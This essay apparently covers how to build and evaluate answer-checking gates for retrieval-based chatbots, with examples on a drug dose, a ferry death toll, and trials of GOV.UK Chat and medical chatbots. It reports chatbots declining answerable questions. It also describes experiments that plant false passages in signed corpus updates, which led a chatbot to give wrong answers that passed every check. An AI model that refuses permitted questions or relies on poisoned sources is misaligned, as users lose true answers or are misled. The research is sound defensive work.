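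On attribution, Pham and Tran's two-part answers are evidence about what answers contain, but there is little evidence about what readers do with them. An example from Britain suggests that AP's rule of putting the attribution in the same sentence as the claim is sensible, because a note that a claim is unsupported will do little good if it comes paragraphs later. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a group that helps taxpayers on low incomes, describes asking the government's chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a heating payment. The answer began with a confident no and only further down suggested checking total income, which could push the person over the £35,000 limit.

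The case for having a named person decide exceptions rests almost entirely on analogy. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a similar practice at the *New York Times*, which used an AI search tool on a large release of documents. More than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions between February and mid-June, knowing that its reports could be wrong and that they had to check every finding against the cited documents. At least 20 of the reports contributed to published articles, but the description gives no error rates. People who decide exceptions also make mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a system passes declined cases to someone else, the output of the whole system should be judged.

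The case for giving corpora a corrections log is strong, because Gracia found uncorrected EU law in training data. There is also some evidence about how to build one. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) put a chatbot on a small computer without a network connection and updated its corpus with digitally signed packages. Checking only the signature and contents let through six of nine attacks on the update process. A fuller check, which also covered the version, the expiry date and whether the publisher had revoked the package, rejected those six.

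Changing the stored text does not withdraw answers that the gate has already approved. In Alpay and Alpay's system, the publishing step checked whether the answer or the request had changed since approval, but not whether the evidence had. An answer approved on Monday could therefore be published on Wednesday, even if a correction on Tuesday had removed its support.

### A dose and a death toll

Suppose a patient has just started methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, and asks a chatbot how to take it and when it will work. The chatbot's draft answer contains three claims: the drug can take several weeks to work, the patient should take it once a day, and many people prefer to take it in the evening. The second claim is a dangerous mistake, because arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week.

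The gate sets the 99% threshold for the dose and a much lower one for the time of day. The treatment guideline in the corpus supports the first claim and contradicts the second. Before replacing the second claim with "once a week", the gate checks the log for a correction to the guideline, then searches other sources for a later warning from the medicines regulator. Five hospital leaflets that repeat the guideline don't count as additional sources. The released sentence gives the weekly dose and the guideline's name and date.

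The guideline contains nothing about evenings, and nobody would expect it to, so the gate can release that claim with a note or drop it. If the regulator's dose differs from the guideline's, the question goes to a named pharmacist or doctor, and the patient gets a telephone number instead of a compromise between the two doses.

Suppose a ferry sinks, and an hour later someone asks how many people died and why. The draft answer is that 14 people died because the ferry was overloaded. A web search returns six pages with a death toll. Five reprint one agency report, which attributes the figure of 14 to a port official. The sixth is from a local newspaper that phoned the hospital and was told 11. The two origins disagree, so the gate releases both figures with their sources and times.

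The gate holds the claim about overloading for the duty editor because it comes from one passenger's post and blames somebody for the deaths. The search for refutation must cover newer reports, since finding no contradiction in an archive saved that morning doesn't support the claim. The gate should also reject a page about a ferry that sank on the same route last year. Pages on a related subject with different facts accounted for 32.7% of the 1,497 wrong answers in Stanford HAI's news test.

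Approval of the death toll should expire after perhaps half an hour. When the official figure changes, the new log entry replaces the old one in the corpus, and anyone who returns to the conversation should see the correction.

### When the reference is also the answer key

To learn whether these settings help, an operator has to grade the answers. The main risk in evaluating a gate is using the corpus itself as the answer key. This is convenient, but it counts every error the gate takes from the corpus as a success.

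The stronger model in the worked example is right 98% of the time. If a reference is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's, replacing the model's answers with the reference's lowers accuracy from 98% to 95%. But grading the answers against the same reference makes this gate appear to raise accuracy by seven points, because the model's own answers match the reference on only 93% of questions, while the replaced answers always match it.

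Two experiments with planted errors show how grading a gate against its own references can hide mistakes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that their chatbot had answered correctly and gave it a validly signed package containing false passages on those subjects. It then answered none of them correctly. In 14 cases it gave the planted answer, and 13 of those passed every check on the answer. A grader who used the package as the answer key would have marked those 13 as correct. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a gate whose designers deliberately supplied wrong facts and kept a sealed answer key elsewhere. In one group of cases, the gate released and certified the wrong answer in 169 of 431 pairings, and only the sealed key revealed the errors.

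Published evaluations often test a system with the same source that supplies its answers. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) defines factual accuracy as "all facts verified against GOV.UK sources", and the British government's chatbot also gets its answers from GOV.UK. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that giving models a German clinical guideline cut invented content from 42% to 4% on questions that came from the guideline. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) graded a certified medical chatbot against American guidelines that the chatbot had retrieved more than half the time.

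These are fair tests of whether a system reports its source correctly, which is useful to know. For some questions, such as what a guideline recommends or how many days of leave a handbook allows, that is all that matters. But the tests can't detect an error in the guideline.

An answer key taken from a single outside source has a milder version of the problem. In the news test, the answer key came from BBC reports. A BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while one chatbot found the widely repeated figure of 10–12% on an industry website and answered 10%. The test counted this as an error. It may well be one, but confirming that would require employment records, not another news report.

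Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked the solutions that people had written for P-FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles that researchers use to grade AI reasoning. Each step in a solution cites the premises it relies on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program tested whether each step followed from the premises it cited.

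Of 1,305 steps, 230 failed. When the program rechecked those with all of the puzzle's premises, 191 passed, so the writer had usually left out a citation. For instance, one step concluded that a German politician had sat in two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza read the remaining 39 failures by hand.

| Why the step failed | Steps |
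|---|---|
| Incomplete or mismatched citation | 191 |
| Mistake in the human reasoning | 21 |
| Mistake in the translation into logic | 11 |
| Mistake in the puzzle's own annotation | 7 |

A grader who blamed every failure on bad reasoning would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Ansari and Liza had already set aside 354 of 763 puzzles because the formal premises didn't yield the labeled answer. In a sample of 50 steps that passed the check, four translations still didn't match the original sentence. With a gate, too, when an answer disagrees with the key, someone should find out whether the fault is in the answer, the key or the program that compared them before counting the disagreement.

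### One set of answers, four treatments

In a sound test, the operator saves one set of draft answers and runs it with no gate, with filtering, with replacing and with attributing. If the model wrote new answers for each version, chance differences between drafts would obscure the effect of the gate.

The correct answers should come from primary records outside the corpus, such as the state's own legal documents for a Medicaid limit, or the official count some weeks later for the ferry. Two people should grade each answer without knowing which version produced it, and the operator should report the answers they disagree on instead of forcing a verdict. For facts that change, one day's answers aren't enough. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found outdated information presented as current.

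Choosing questions at random would yield too few on which the reference is wrong, outdated or missing the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues had 1,000 questions, but their documents lacked the answer to only 18. One system answered those questions anyway in 22% of trials, and the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 35%. The operator should therefore deliberately include many questions of these three kinds. Corrections logs and recent changes in the law are good places to find them, though they reveal only errors that somebody has noticed.

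Rates from a sample like that don't describe ordinary use, as *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns about its own deliberately hard test cases. The operator has to weight the results to match the mix of questions in real use. Suppose the operator checks a random sample of users' questions and finds that the reference is right on 82%, wrong or outdated on 8% and doesn't cover the other 10%. If the test has 400 questions of the first kind, 400 of the second and 200 of the third, each question counts as 2.05, 0.2 and 0.5 questions respectively.

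The table shows what such a test might find. The numbers are invented, and they assume that the checker makes no mistakes and that every answer is a single claim. When the reference doesn't address the claim, the version that replaces answers has no replacement, so it withholds the answer.

| Invented results per 1,000 real questions | No gate | Filter | Replace | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
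| Answers released | 1,000 | 775 | 900 | 1,000 |
| True answers released | 875 | 750 | 820 | 875 |
| Accuracy of released answers | 87.5% | 96.8% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| False blocks | 0 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Shared errors | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Imported errors | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Other false answers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100, with a warning |
| Serious errors among all false answers | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15, of which 10 with a warning |

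Filtering raises accuracy by nine points but gives users 125 fewer true answers, a loss of one in seven. Replacing also raises accuracy and lowers the number of true answers, and it releases more serious errors than having no gate. Someone who saw only the accuracy row would approve both methods, because that row doesn't show the lost answers or the serious errors.

Without the weighting, the same data would be misleading in the other direction, making the filter look useless. Accuracy on the raw test questions is about 75% both with no gate and with the filter, because the corpus is wrong on half of the questions it has an answer for.

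A drop in false answers doesn't prove that a gate selects the right answers to withhold either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the number of false ones. Withholding 225 of these answers at random would cut the false ones from 125 to about 97. The filter cuts them to 25, so most of the reduction in this example comes from which answers it withholds, but a test should include random withholding as a comparison.

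Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. Say a withheld answer and an ordinary false answer each count as one penalty point. If a serious error counts as five, as it might on a film trivia site, the total is 185 points with no gate, 270 with the filter and 260 with replacing, so the operator should not use a gate. If a serious error counts as 50, as it might for medical questions, the total is 860 with no gate, 495 with the filter and 1,160 with replacing, so the filter is best.

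Attribution's place in that order depends on how users respond to its warnings. If they ignore the warnings, the result is the same as having no gate. If they discard every answer with a warning, the result is the same as using the filter, because 125 of the 225 warnings are on true answers. Grading the text alone can't show how users will respond, so this version needs a test with real users.

### Why sixteen cases are too few

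*The Brain That Goes Quiet* (Jo, 2026) describes a system in which a large model writes answers in advance and a gate checks each one against its source document before storing it. Jo tested the gate on 16 cases, and it blocked all ten deliberately corrupted answers and passed all six sound ones.

If the gate misses a share m of corrupted answers, the chance that it catches ten in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰. When m is 26%, that chance is still about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard, catching all ten is compatible with a gate that misses a quarter of corrupted answers. By the same arithmetic, passing all six sound answers is compatible with a gate that wrongly blocks up to 39% of sound answers.

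| Corrupted answers tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If the gate misses even one, the operator needs about 473 cases to show a rate below 1%.

That holds only if the cases are independent and resemble the errors that will turn up in use. Ten variations on one question are closer to one case than to ten. Do Rosario and colleagues ran their 18 unanswerable questions three times each, so their 54 trials cover only 18 questions. Jo's corrupted answers contained fairly explicit errors, such as a changed number or a reversed conclusion, and Jo expects the gate to do worse on subtle ones. With only 16 cases, Jo reasonably claims only that the gate works at its current setting.

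### Trials that count withheld answers

A few recent tests report accuracy and withheld answers together. The largest public test is of the British government's chatbot, which checks its answers before release. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot was 90% accurate and answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gave, about 79% of those questions got an accurate answer. In the later of two pilots, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 such questions, a fairly large sample. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance over the first 15,000 questions of live use.

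The tax specialists at LITRG found lower accuracy, though on a much smaller set of questions and only about tax. When they asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. Graders who worked from the law, or from a fuller reading of the guidance, would have caught this error.

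In the best documented medical trial, German doctors offered patients ten chatbots, each limited to the guideline for one rheumatic disease (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*). Over five months the chatbots handled 6,291 questions and declined 263 of them (4.2%). A rheumatologist reviewed the refusals and found that the guideline contained answers to 45 of the declined questions. These were under 1% of all questions, so needless refusals were rare. The chatbots had instructions to keep to the guideline, but no separate gate and no way to refer urgent cases to a doctor.

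The team also rated correctness separately from guideline support, which avoids treating the guideline as an answer key. But an automated judge did most of the rating, and its ratings of guideline support agreed poorly with a rheumatologist's. Patients liked 93% of the answers they rated, but someone who had to ask the question can't be expected to notice a wrong answer.

Do Rosario and colleagues compared three commercial systems on the same 1,000 documents.

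| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Questions declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Answered although the documents lacked the answer | 22% | 98% | 17% |

The three products are nearly the same on accuracy alone. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product declined to answer most often, but their scoring puts OpenAI first. That scoring also penalises every answer the documents don't support, even a true one, and 33 of Gemini's 53 unsupported answers were true. Without the penalty, Gemini's score rises from 0.79 to 0.85, close to OpenAI's 0.87. The penalty makes sense for questions about a company handbook but not for general knowledge.

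None of these trials ran the same answers with and without a gate, so we can't separate the gate's effect from what the model would have done anyway. Outsiders can't measure that effect either. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the government's chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax and, on the third attempt, got a message that the response hadn't met the content guidelines. Only the operator has the text of the stopped answer, which may have been misleading or a good summary of the published rules.
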